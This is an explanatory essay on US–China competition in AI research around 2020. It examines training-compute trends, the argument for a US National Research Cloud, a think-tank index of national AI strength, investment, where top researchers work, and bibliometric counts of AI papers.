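# The United States and China in AI research around 2020, and whether access to computing power protected the American lead

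## Why did computing power become part of the US–China comparison?

The United States and China are the two largest national centres of artificial intelligence (AI) research. Around 2020, a group of American universities, a federal commission and several technology companies argued that the United States was ahead but could lose its lead to foreign competitors, above all China, because most US researchers could not get enough computing power.

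Comparisons of national research usually count scientists, papers and money. Computing power joined that list because of the way developers make modern AI systems.

### What is a training run, and how do people count compute?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed the network a very large number of examples, and a program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to bring the network's answers closer to the right ones. One complete run of this process, called a training run, produces a model that its owner can copy and use many times. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name three technical inputs to this process: data, algorithms (the procedures applied to the data) and computing power. Skilled people have to supply and combine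 all three.

Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. People measure it either by the amount of hardware or by the number of operations done. The basic unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A petaflop/s is a million billion operations per second. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does by running at that speed for a day, about 10²⁰ operations. Like a kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time.

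AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, shows how the count works. Processing one picture took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, which is two operations each. Working out the corrections to the weights brings the total to three times that. The training set held 1.2 million pictures, and the network went through it about 90 times:

0.75 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly 0.005 petaflop/s-days.

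A second estimate gives almost the same figure. AlexNet's developers used two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for drawing images on a screen that also suit neural networks because they do many operations at once. The estimate comes from multiplying the combined speed of the two chips by five and a half days, assuming that they did useful work a third of the time.

### OpenAI's trend of 2018 and its correction

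Both methods come from OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), the analysis that made compute a talking point in Washington. OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems from AlexNet onwards. By the time of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, the largest training runs used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or growth of about 11.5 times a year. (Some later texts give the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure in OpenAI's original wording, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves.) Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer chips double in capacity every two years, compute would have grown only sevenfold over the whole period.

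Better chips explain part of the rise in computing power used to train AI systems, but OpenAI found that most of it happened because researchers had learned to use more chips at once and had become willing to pay for them. AlexNet needed two GPUs for less than a week, which a desktop computer could provide. Neural Architecture Search, a later project in which one program designs others, needed a data centre to run 800 GPUs for 28 days.

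OpenAI's analysis also lists important results that took very little compute. One is the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. By OpenAI's estimate, that work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than a ten-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero took. Even so, OpenAI advised policymakers in a later addendum to consider more funding for academic AI research, since some kinds of it were becoming more expensive.

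*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found that the computing power used to train milestone AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, rather than every 3.4 months as OpenAI had estimated. The paper collected 123 systems, while OpenAI had fitted its trend to 15. When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to OpenAI's period, they got 3.7 months, so OpenAI's estimate was about right for those years. But from late 2015 a few companies had begun to train models 10 to 100 times larger than everyone else's. Fitting a single trend to both groups counts this one-time jump as steady growth, which makes the doubling time look shorter.

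Growth in the compute used by the largest models then slowed. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, the maximum would have grown more than 500-fold between the two systems.

*Training Compute of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 update from Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains the successor to this dataset, estimates that training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year. It treats the AlphaGo programs as a special case because most of their compute went into playing simulated games to generate data. The latest figures in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, from November 2026, are at the upper end of that range.

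| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest training runs, 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models of regular size, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Exceptionally large models, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
| Epoch AI | Notable models, 2010–May 2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1 times |
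| Epoch AI | Leading language models, 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5 times |

The correction makes a large difference over a few years. Growth of 11.5 times a year multiplies the compute used in the leading runs by about 1,500 over three years, while growth of 4.5 times a year multiplies it by about 90. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law accounts for a little less than a factor of three of either increase. Those who relied on OpenAI's trend in 2020 therefore overstated how fast the largest runs were outgrowing what universities could afford. They were still right that the gap was widening, since no ordinary research grant grows 90-fold in three years.

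### Why did governments take an interest?

Universities worried about computing power because of its rising cost, but governments had a further reason to look at it, because they can count it and control it. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas chips are physical goods. Sastry and colleagues point out that large-scale AI work often needs thousands of chips in one data centre, which uses a lot of electricity. Outsiders can detect such a site and estimate its capacity. A government can also block a buyer from getting the most advanced chips, because only a few companies can design and make them. However, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins warn in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that computing power is not a uniform commodity like oil. A chip or machine that is excellent at one task may be poor at another, so a national total can mislead.

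In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to match the advanced countries in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). In the plan, the council admitted that China lacked major original results in areas including high-end chips, and it called for supercomputing centres to do more for AI.

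### The argument of 2020

In March 2020 John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li, who directed Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), wrote in Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* (2020) that the United States "has been and remains a leader in AI research", but that falling government investment and researchers' lack of compute and data threatened that position. They proposed a National Research Cloud, a publicly backed supply of computing and data for academics. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, supported the plan, according to VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). The Washington Times (2020) reported that Google, IBM and Microsoft joined the universities in calling it urgent to keep the country from falling behind foreign competitors.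 Many of these supporters had an interest in the outcome, since the universities would receive the computing, and Google and Microsoft are among the largest companies that sell it.

A clear short statement of the case is CSIS's *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, which William Crumpler wrote in 2020 as a research assistant at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Set out in full, the argument has six steps:

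1. The United States leads in AI. Crumpler took this as his starting point, as Etchemendy and Li did, and gave no measure of the lead.
2. China is closing the gap. On this Crumpler offered only one observation, that concern about computing power was a major factor in the Chinese government's recent focus on AI chips and high-performance computing. That is evidence of what Beijing wanted, and it does not show how far China had come.
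3. The American lead depends partly on university research. University laboratories can take risky bets on long projects, Crumpler argued, while corporate laboratories lean towards applied work.
4. That research increasingly needs large amounts of compute. Here he cited the 3.4-month doubling and the $1.5 million in computing that Google had spent on training a single chatbot, Meena.
5. Academics cannot get it. Costs like Meena's were out of the question for almost every university group, and Crumpler expected discouraged researchers to leave for companies, which would deprive the next generation of its teachers.
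6. Public compute would therefore protect the lead. Free or discounted access, with expert help, would keep universities at the front of the field.

The following sections test each step separately. Steps 1 and 2 compare the United States with China, but step 5 compares American academics with American companies. A gap between Stanford and Google does not by itself put the United States behind another country. It would if Chinese academics had better access to computing power, or if a shortage made American discoveries dwindle while Chinese ones continued. Crumpler gave no figure for the computing power available to Chinese researchers, and Etchemendy and Li did not mention China.

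Step 4 is also open to doubt. Crumpler acknowledged a "vigorous debate" among researchers about how long methods that rely on heavy computing would stay dominant, and OpenAI itself listed breakthroughs that had needed little computing power.

The proposal for public compute could be a good one even if the argument about China failed. In *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research*, Etchemendy told Axios that someone at a college in a state like Kansas had no way to do this research, and that society would benefit if they could. Crumpler worried that a handful of companies would control the field.

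### What does it mean for a country to lead in compute?

The debate often fails to distinguish between the compute located in a country, the compute its firms own, and the compute its researchers can use. If an American company builds a data centre in Ireland and rents it to a laboratory in Germany, the machines count as Irish by location, American by ownership and German by use.

National rankings of computing power usually go by where the machines are located. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) listed about 500 large installations of AI chips, such as GPUs. The United States had about 75 percent of the list's total performance and China had 15 percent. They estimate that the list covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but think the shares are broadly representative. They also caution that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since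 customers can rent many of these systems remotely.

Counting computing power by owner rather than by location gives a different result, because American firms own a great deal of it abroad. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Who operates a data centre also matters, because the operator's home government may claim authority over the facility. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 percent of them by value.

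The argument of 2020 depended on who could use computing power, which is the hardest sense of the term to measure. A researcher needs a machine that suits the work, permission to use it, and money to pay for the time. Government-funded supercomputers serve academics, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that most were not designed for training AI models. Private clusters serve the companies that own them or the firms that rent them. Commercial cloud services are open to anyone who can pay, which for one model, Meena, meant $1.5 million. In data from Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

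A country can therefore host and own the most computing power while most of its researchers have too little. Crumpler saw the United States this way. He assumed that it had an advantage in cloud services, and asked the federal government to make sure that university laboratories could use those services.

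## Who was ahead in 2020 once people, money and data are counted?

Crumpler assumed that the United States led in AI, but several other observers compared the two countries around 2020. They reached different conclusions, largely because they disagreed about which strengths mattered most.

### Verdicts at the time

In *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro and McLaughlin (2021) compared the United States, China and the European Union and found a clear American lead. American AI start-ups raised far more money than Chinese ones, American software firms spent far more on research and development (R&D), and American papers drew more citations on average. But China was improving steadily, and Castro and McLaughlin expected it to close the gap eventually unless the US government funded a more active AI strategy.

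The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, was more worried, mostly because of weaknesses at home. In its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), it described a competition "in computing, data, and talent" and made 66 recommendations. It thought that the government had to invest more in basic research and that the country had too few people with technical skills. Heath (2020) reached a similar verdict that October in *Artificial Intelligence Cold War on the horizon*, writing that the United States led "for now" and that China was catching up rapidly.

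Schmidt went further under his own name in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an August 2020 essay for the Belfer Center written with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. They called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and national security uses of AI. They expected the United States to keep a narrow lead for five years before China caught up and quickly passed it. Allison had published an earlier version alone, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* (2019).

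Much of Allison and Schmidt's evidence concerned the use of AI and China's size. Tencent's payment service had 900 million users in China, while Apple's had 22 million in the United States. Chinese teams took the top five places in an international facial recognition contest in 2018. China graduated 185,000 computer scientists a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States, and its 1.4 billion people produced more data than any other population.

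Allison and Schmidt also explained what would prove them wrong. They argued that China would win if progress over the next decade came mainly from applying known methods, because it had more data. If progress came from breakthroughs, the United States would have the advantage, since it employed half of the world's leading AI researchers and could recruit from every country. They added that "brain power matters more than computing power", a surprising claim from Schmidt, who supported the National Research Cloud.

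Others thought such warnings were overblown. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, noted that the phrase "AI arms race" had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. Dean Garfield, who led an American technology trade group, called fears of a Chinese edge "grounded in hysteria". The doubters could point to China's difficulty in keeping its researchers. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reported that the number of Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had risen nearly tenfold in a decade, but many of them had left China.

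Schmidt's own forecasts also give some reason for caution. In 2017, as Zwetsloot and colleagues recall, he predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and be better than the United States by 2025. In 2020, he and Allison still put the United States ahead and pushed the expected crossover back to about 2025. In November 2024, he told a Harvard forum that the United States was falling behind, a change from his earlier remarks there (The Harvard Crimson, 2024).

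### How the Center's index works

Castro and McLaughlin gave the United States 44.6 points out of 100, China 32.0 and the European Union 23.3. Their choice of weights heavily affects these totals, so the scores are less precise than they look.

The original index of 2019 had 30 measures in six categories, and the 2021 edition added one more. Each measure has a fixed number of points, and the three regions split them in proportion to their figures. Private investment in AI firms, for example, has 5 points. In 2019 American firms raised $14.3 billion, Chinese firms $5.6 billion and European firms $3.2 billion, about $23.2 billion in all. The points are then:

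- United States: 14.3 ÷ 23.2 × 5 ≈ 3.1
- China: 5.6 ÷ 23.2 × 5 ≈ 1.2
- European Union: 3.2 ÷ 23.2 × 5 ≈ 0.7

Where comparable figures did not exist, as for regulation, Castro and McLaughlin ranked the regions and split the points in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. Adding up the measures gives the category scores. (They differ slightly from the published totals because of rounding.)

| Category | Points available | United States | China | European Union |
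|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | 15 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Research | 15 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Firms and investment | 25 | 15.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Hardware | 10 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Adoption | 10 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Data | 25 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 5.3 |

In the 2019 edition, the United States scored 44.2, China 32.3 and the European Union 23.5. The American lead over China then grew from 11.9 points to 12.6, even though China narrowed the gap, or extended its own lead, on more than half of the measures that Castro and McLaughlin updated. The overall lead grew because the United States did very well on a few measures worth many points, above all private investment.

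The index was also poor at detecting recent change. Castro and McLaughlin had new figures for only 15 of the original measures. Their talent figures dated from 2017 and 2018, and their adoption figures from 2018, so later changes in either could not affect the 2021 scores.

The size of the American lead depends heavily on how the categories are weighted. Without firms and investment, the United States scores 29.1 and China 27.9, so that category accounts for 11.4 points of the 12.6-point lead. The category also includes highly cited patent families going back to 1960, of which the United States had 28,031 and China 691. These counts reflect American industry in past decades more than AI in 2020.

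China's score has a similar weakness, because data and adoption supply 19.3 of its 32.0 points and both mostly reflect the size of its population. Castro and McLaughlin acknowledged that nobody had a straightforward measure of the data available for AI, so they used substitutes such as broadband subscriptions (449 million in China and 114 million in the United States) and the number of people who paid by phone. When they adjusted every measure for the size of the workforce, the United States scored 58.0, the European Union 24.2 and China 17.8.

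If all six categories count equally, the United States leads China by about 43 to 34. Changing the weights therefore affects the size of the gap more than the order of the two countries. For AI research, the relevant categories are talent, research and hardware, where the United States had 20.2 of the 40 available points and China had 8.5. This large lead does not depend on start-up funding. Allison and Schmidt saw a much closer contest because they gave more importance to data and the use of AI, the two areas in which the Center also put China first.

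Computing power had little influence on the result. Castro and McLaughlin cited OpenAI's trend to show that compute was becoming more important, but they gave hardware only 10 points, 4 for supercomputers and 6 for the chip industry. No measure covered the computing that university researchers could use. The index therefore supports the claim that the United States led, but it cannot show whether a shortage of compute threatened that lead.

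### Who spent more?

The sources disagree about private investment before 2019. Castro and McLaughlin estimated that American AI firms raised $10.7 billion in 2018 and Chinese firms $5.4 billion. In the Belfer Center essay, Allison and Schmidt wrote that of every ten venture capital dollars invested in AI that year, five went to Chinese start-ups and four to American ones. AI firms have no standard industrial category, so analysts have to decide which companies to include. Investors also kept the size of many deals secret. Castro and McLaughlin used each region's median deal size to fill in more than 20 percent of the amounts, which would understate any unusually large deals.

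The funding figures in the index also changed sharply from year to year. Chinese AI firms raised 80 percent as much as American ones between 2017 and 2018, but only about 40 percent as much in 2019, possibly because American venture capital firms cut their investment in Chinese start-ups of all kinds from nearly $20 billion to $5 billion. This relative fall in Chinese funding helped widen the American lead in the index, although a downturn in venture capital is weak evidence of the quality of a country's research.

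Corporate R&D spending is a steadier measure. Among the 2,500 companies that spent the most on R&D worldwide in 2019, American software and computer services firms spent $124.5 billion and Chinese ones $23.7 billion. The Chinese total was 19 percent of the American one, up from 15 percent in the previous edition of the ranking. The dollar gap still widened, because American spending grew by roughly $40 billion, more than the Chinese firms spent in total. A few giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Facebook account for much of the difference. The median firm spent about the same in both countries, $131 million in the United States and $121 million in China. These amounts cover all software research, not just AI, because companies do not usually report their AI spending separately.

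Nobody could say with confidence which government spent more. Castro and McLaughlin put US federal spending on AI research at $1.1 billion for civilian work in the 2020 fiscal year and roughly $4 billion for defence. Estimates for China in 2018 ranged from $2 billion to $8 billion and relied on several assumptions, so Chinese public spending may have been less than half the American total or well above it. Schmidt nevertheless warned that China would lead the world in AI unless the United States spent billions of dollars more on research (Vanian, 2020, *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*).

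The gap in private money has since become much larger. Fortune (2026) reports, from Stanford's annual AI Index, that private AI investment in 2025 reached $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That is a ratio of 23 to 1, compared with about 2.5 to 1 in the Center's figures for 2019, though the two datasets do not count exactly the same things. The Next Web (2026), also citing the Stanford report, notes that private investment data leave out the money China's government channels through state-backed investment funds. The true ratio is therefore probably smaller, but nobody has a reliable figure for it.

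### Where did the leading researchers work?

The best evidence for an American lead in 2020 was about people. MacroPolo, a think tank on China at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, sampled 675 authors with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. The conference accepts about a fifth of submitted papers, so MacroPolo treated these authors as roughly the top 20 percent of the field. It used the country of each author's first degree as a stand-in for nationality.

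According to MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), American institutions employed nearly 60 percent of these researchers and Chinese institutions 10.6 percent. But more of them had taken their first degree in China than in any other country, about 29 percent compared with 20 percent in the United States. Of those who had studied in China, more than half had moved to the United States and only 34 percent were in China.

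The United States led because it attracted researchers from other countries. Scientists with foreign undergraduate degrees produced two-thirds of the top-tier work at American institutions. Most of them had arrived as graduate students and stayed. Of the Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88 percent still worked there and 10 percent had returned to China.

Allison and Schmidt had written that four out of five Chinese students abroad now returned home. Their figure covers students of every subject and level in every foreign country, so it is consistent with MacroPolo's, which is more relevant to the small group that does leading AI research.

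American doctoral programmes depended on foreign students too. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that people without American citizenship earned nearly half of the doctorates in AI-related fields at American universities. China produced more doctorates in these fields than the United States, and its number was growing faster.

In 2020 the American government was making it harder for foreign researchers to come to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe actual and proposed limits on student visas from 2018 onwards, and long delays for Chinese applicants renewing their visas. In February 2020, because of Covid-19, the Trump administration barred entry to foreign nationals who had been in China during the previous two weeks. Politicians also proposed banning visas for Chinese graduate students in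 science and engineering, and suspending a programme that lets foreign graduates work in the United States for one to three years.

MacroPolo calculated the effects of the strictest immigration measures, assuming that everyone affected would go home. Cancelling the visas of Chinese students alone would cut the number of top-tier AI students in the United States by 32 percent. If every researcher of Chinese origin had to leave, the United States would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers, the number in China would more than double, and the American lead over China would shrink by two-thirds. This is an extreme case, since some of those people would surely move to other countries instead. Even so, immigration policy could have damaged the American position in a few years, whatever happened to computing power.

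The commission and the Center recognised this. The commissioners wanted the government to recruit "the best minds from around the world", and Castro and McLaughlin asked Congress to raise the limit on H-1B visas for skilled workers.

### What has happened to the talent lead since?

The United States had lost its lead in top researchers by 2025, on at least one count. MacroPolo repeated its study with authors from NeurIPS 2022. Carnegie China, another think tank, later compared 2022 with 2025, as reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

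| Study | Year of data | Top researchers working in the United States | Top researchers working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacroPolo | 2019 | 59% | 11% |
| MacroPolo | 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Carnegie China | 2022 | 46.4% | 27.1% |
| Carnegie China | 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% |

The two studies differ by about four points on the American share in 2022, so small changes between them mean little, but a difference of that size is far too small to explain a fall from 59 to 34 percent in six years.

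The change came mostly from young Chinese researchers staying in China, and much less from established ones leaving America. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three worked elsewhere. Those who returned were unusually influential. One, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

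Meanwhile, fewer Chinese graduates were leaving China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* describes The Economist's new version of the tracker, based on NeurIPS 2025. About half of the authors had begun their studies in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, and nearly 70 percent of these had remained there, about twice the earlier share. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in 2025, is an example. The Hoover Institution (2026) found that more than half of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's main papers had never had an affiliation outside China, and that most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China.

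Counts of conference authors miss people whose employers do not publish their work, so they could understate the strength of a country whose best researchers have moved into secretive companies. Of the 87 people who stayed in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 41 worked for American companies and 40 were professors.

Another widely quoted figure is less useful for comparing the two countries. Stanford HAI (2026) announced that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had dropped 89 percent since 2017, and that the country still had the most AI researchers "by far". However, the mobility data in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measure net flow (arrivals minus departures). Net flow fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, so slightly more people still came than left. The data can show that America has become less attractive to researchers from countries such as India, Germany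 and Canada. But because they leave out China, they cannot show how many people moved between America and China, or which of the two has more researchers.

Chinese companies have begun to recruit from American laboratories. Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* names Wu Yonghui, who left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Some Chinese employers now match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries. CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*, based on interviews with founders and recruiters, describes selective movement in both directions rather than a simple reversal. China was still the second-largest source of foreign students in the United States in the 2024–25 academic year.

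China has had far less success recruiting foreign researchers. It has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire from abroad. Even so, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way. Allison and Schmidt were right that China would have to rely almost entirely on its own population, but they did not foresee how much it could achieve by doing so. By 2025, China had a larger share of top researchers than the United States in Carnegie China's count.

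## Had Chinese research papers caught up with American ones?

By 2020, Chinese institutions published more AI papers than American institutions did, and about as many of the most-cited papers. The United States still led at the top AI conferences, and its papers were cited more on average. Papers provide a record of China's progress going back decades, but they don't include unpublished work.

### How do analysts count a country's papers?

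Every such study involves four choices, and each of them can change which country comes out ahead:

- which database to search. Scopus and Web of Science are commercial indexes that hold mostly English-language work. Microsoft Academic Graph and its successor, OpenAlex, are larger. China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI) holds papers in Chinese;
- what to treat as an AI paper. Analysts search for keywords, rely on the database's subject labels, or train a program to recognise AI papers;
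- how to assign a paper to a country. Analysts normally go by the institution where an author works, so a Chinese citizen at Stanford counts as American;
- what to count. The options include all papers, all citations, or only highly cited papers, meaning those in the top 10, 5 or 1 percent of their year.

The number of Chinese papers found depends heavily on the language of the search. In *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) searched Scopus for "machine learning" and found 4,365 articles from Chinese institutions. The same term in Chinese returned 10,733 articles on CNKI, a Chinese database. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore added CNKI to its collection of papers, as its *Counting AI Research* explains.

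Studies differ in how they credit papers with authors from more than one country. Suppose a paper has four authors in the United States, one in China and one in France. Under full counting, each country gets one paper. Under fractional counting, the United States gets 4/6 of a paper, and China and France get 1/6 each. CSET uses full counting, while *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses fractional counting.

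CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* shows how much the results depend on method. It found that from 2018 to 2022 Chinese researchers published more papers in the top 10 percent for AI as a whole, but that Americans published more in two of its main branches, machine learning and natural language processing. For the same years, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, had put China ahead in machine learning and found the two countries about level in language processing. The two organisations used different databases, ways of finding relevant papers, rules for credit and comparison groups for ranking papers.

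### When did China start to publish more?

Estimates of when China overtook the United States range from the mid-2000s to the late 2010s. The Allen Institute's *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (Cady and Etzioni, 2019) gives one of the earliest dates. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, which counted journal and conference papers separately, gives two of the latest. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gives a date in between, based on DBLP, an index of computer science literature.

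| Study | Papers counted | Year China passed the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Hung | OpenAlex, fractional counting | 2005–2006 |
| Cady and Etzioni | Microsoft Academic Graph, full counting | 2006 |
| Ish and colleagues | Scopus, English only, 64 search terms | 2008 |
| Min and colleagues | DBLP | 2014–2015 |
| AI Index | Microsoft Academic Graph, journals | 2004 briefly, then 2017 |
| AI Index | Microsoft Academic Graph, conferences | 2019 |

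Some of the spread in dates reflects a real reversal. In Hung's data, China's share of the world's AI papers climbed to 28.7 percent in 2010, fell to 17.0 percent in 2015 and then rose again. The American share was 15.6 percent in 2015, and the two countries were nearly level in 2016 and 2017. Analysts will therefore choose a date in the mid-2000s if they look for when China first passed the United States, and about ten years later if they look for the start of its present lead.

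Min and colleagues also report that the United States had 17,760 more AI papers than China from 2000 to 2019, a lead of 14 percent. That total includes the years when China published little. When they left out papers with authors in more than one country, the American lead fell to 2.5 percent. China was ahead in their yearly counts from 2014 or 2015 onwards.

By the end of the decade, China clearly led in most counts of AI papers. Using Scopus, Castro and McLaughlin found 24,929 Chinese AI papers and 16,233 American ones for 2018.

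Ish and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, covered the longest period, with American data from 1962 to 2018 and Chinese data from 1981 to 2018. The number of papers grew exponentially in each country. Their fitted rates work out at about 11 percent a year for the United States and 34 percent for China until 2008, when the two countries drew level. Chinese growth then slowed to about 7.5 percent a year. They suggest that some outside limit, such as the number of journals that accept AI papers, may have held both countries back. Their data leave out papers in Chinese, so they probably understate China's output.

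They also measured China's lag for each search term, defined as the number of years China took to publish as many papers as the United States had published in a given year. In 1987, for example, American institutions produced 75 papers on neural networks. China first reached that number in 1993, so the lag was six years. The average lag shrank by about 0.6 years each year and reached zero in mid-2011, three years after China had matched the United States in total volume. The average lag took longer to close largely because China had concentrated on neural networks and was slower to catch up in other topics.

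A second test compared the two countries' mixes of topics. Ish and colleagues measured the distance between them by adding up the differences in each topic's share of papers and halving the sum. If neural networks made up 30 percent of one country's papers and 50 percent of the other's, and all the rest were on one shared topic, the distance would be 0.2. Until about 2010, China's mix in a given year was closer to the American mix of earlier years than to the American mix of that year. Min and colleagues, who compared the keywords of papers, found that China lagged by an average of 5.6 years between 2000 and 2009. The lag fell to one year in 2015 and disappeared in 2018.

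Both results suggest that Chinese researchers had stopped following American topics by the time the debate about compute began. They are weak evidence of quality, because a group's work can be good or bad whether its subject is new or old.

### The Allen Institute's forecast of 2019

The most widely quoted study of the period came from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, which Oren Etzioni ran. Cady and Etzioni analysed over two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018. They ranked each year's papers by citations and worked out how many of the most-cited ones had an American or a Chinese author.

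The American share of the top 10 percent of papers had fallen from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while China's had risen to 26.5 percent, its highest so far. Cady and Etzioni fitted a straight line to the last five years of each country's figures and extended it to predict when China would overtake the United States. They expected this to happen in 2019 for the top 50 percent of papers, early 2020 for the top 10 percent and 2025 for the top 1 percent.

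Their rules for assigning countries were simple:

- an institution was American if its web address ended in .com or .edu;
- it was Chinese if the address ended in .cn or .hk, or if its name contained "China", "Chinese" or one of 11 other words, mostly cities such as Beijing and Shanghai;
- a paper belonged to a country if at least one author's institution did, so a joint paper counted for both;
- a paper in Simplified Chinese counted as Chinese whoever wrote it.

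These rules overcounted American papers in some cases and undercounted them in others. The Chinese company Alibaba counted as American because it has a .com address, while an American government laboratory with a .gov address did not count at all. Cady and Etzioni thought the .com problem was small, because such addresses appeared on fewer than 2 percent of Chinese papers and on 5.2 percent of American ones. They also noticed that Microsoft's large research laboratory in Asia was missing from their list of top Chinese institutions, possibly because of a fault in the database.

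The forecasts were less reliable than the shares. Each line was based on five data points, and the last was the weakest because the data dated from February 2019, when papers from 2018 were at most 14 months old. Cady and Etzioni used the database's estimates of citations for these papers, but got very similar results using only known citations. Since the countries were 2.5 percentage points apart, a small error could easily shift the predicted crossing by a year.

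In the same study, the United States was still "firmly ahead" in best-paper awards, which conference committees choose. Zheng Nanning, who headed an AI institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University, predicted in Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* that China would need another 5 to 10 years to match American and British work on basic theory and algorithms.

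### Which papers had reached parity by 2020?

The AI Index compared citations of journal papers with those of conference papers. In *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research* (2022), CSET looked at the top 5 percent of papers and at everything published at 13 leading AI conferences. The table shows their results alongside those of the Allen Institute and the Center for Data Innovation.

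| Measure | Year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in Scopus (Castro and McLaughlin) | 2018 | 16,233 | 24,929 |
| Share of top-10-percent papers (Cady and Etzioni) | 2018 | 29% | 26.5% |
| Number of top-5-percent papers (CSET) | 2019 | level | level |
| Share of journal citations (AI Index) | 2020 | 19.8% | 20.7% |
| Share of conference citations (AI Index) | 2020 | 40.1% | 11.8% |
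| Share of papers at 13 top conferences (CSET) | 2019 | 51% | 31% |
| Field-weighted citation impact (Castro and McLaughlin) | about 2018 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

China had matched or passed the United States in total papers, journal citations and the number of highly cited papers, but not in conference papers. This is a serious exception, because conferences are the main outlet for leading work in computer science. China was catching up there too. Its share at the 13 conferences had risen from 13 percent in 2010, while the American share had fallen only a little from 55 percent, so most of China's gain must have come from other countries' shares.

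The AI Index also counted conference papers regardless of the conference's standing. China passed the United States in 2019, but the United States led again in 2020, with 19.4 percent of the papers to China's 15.2 percent. The 2020 data were incomplete, so this second reversal may not be real.

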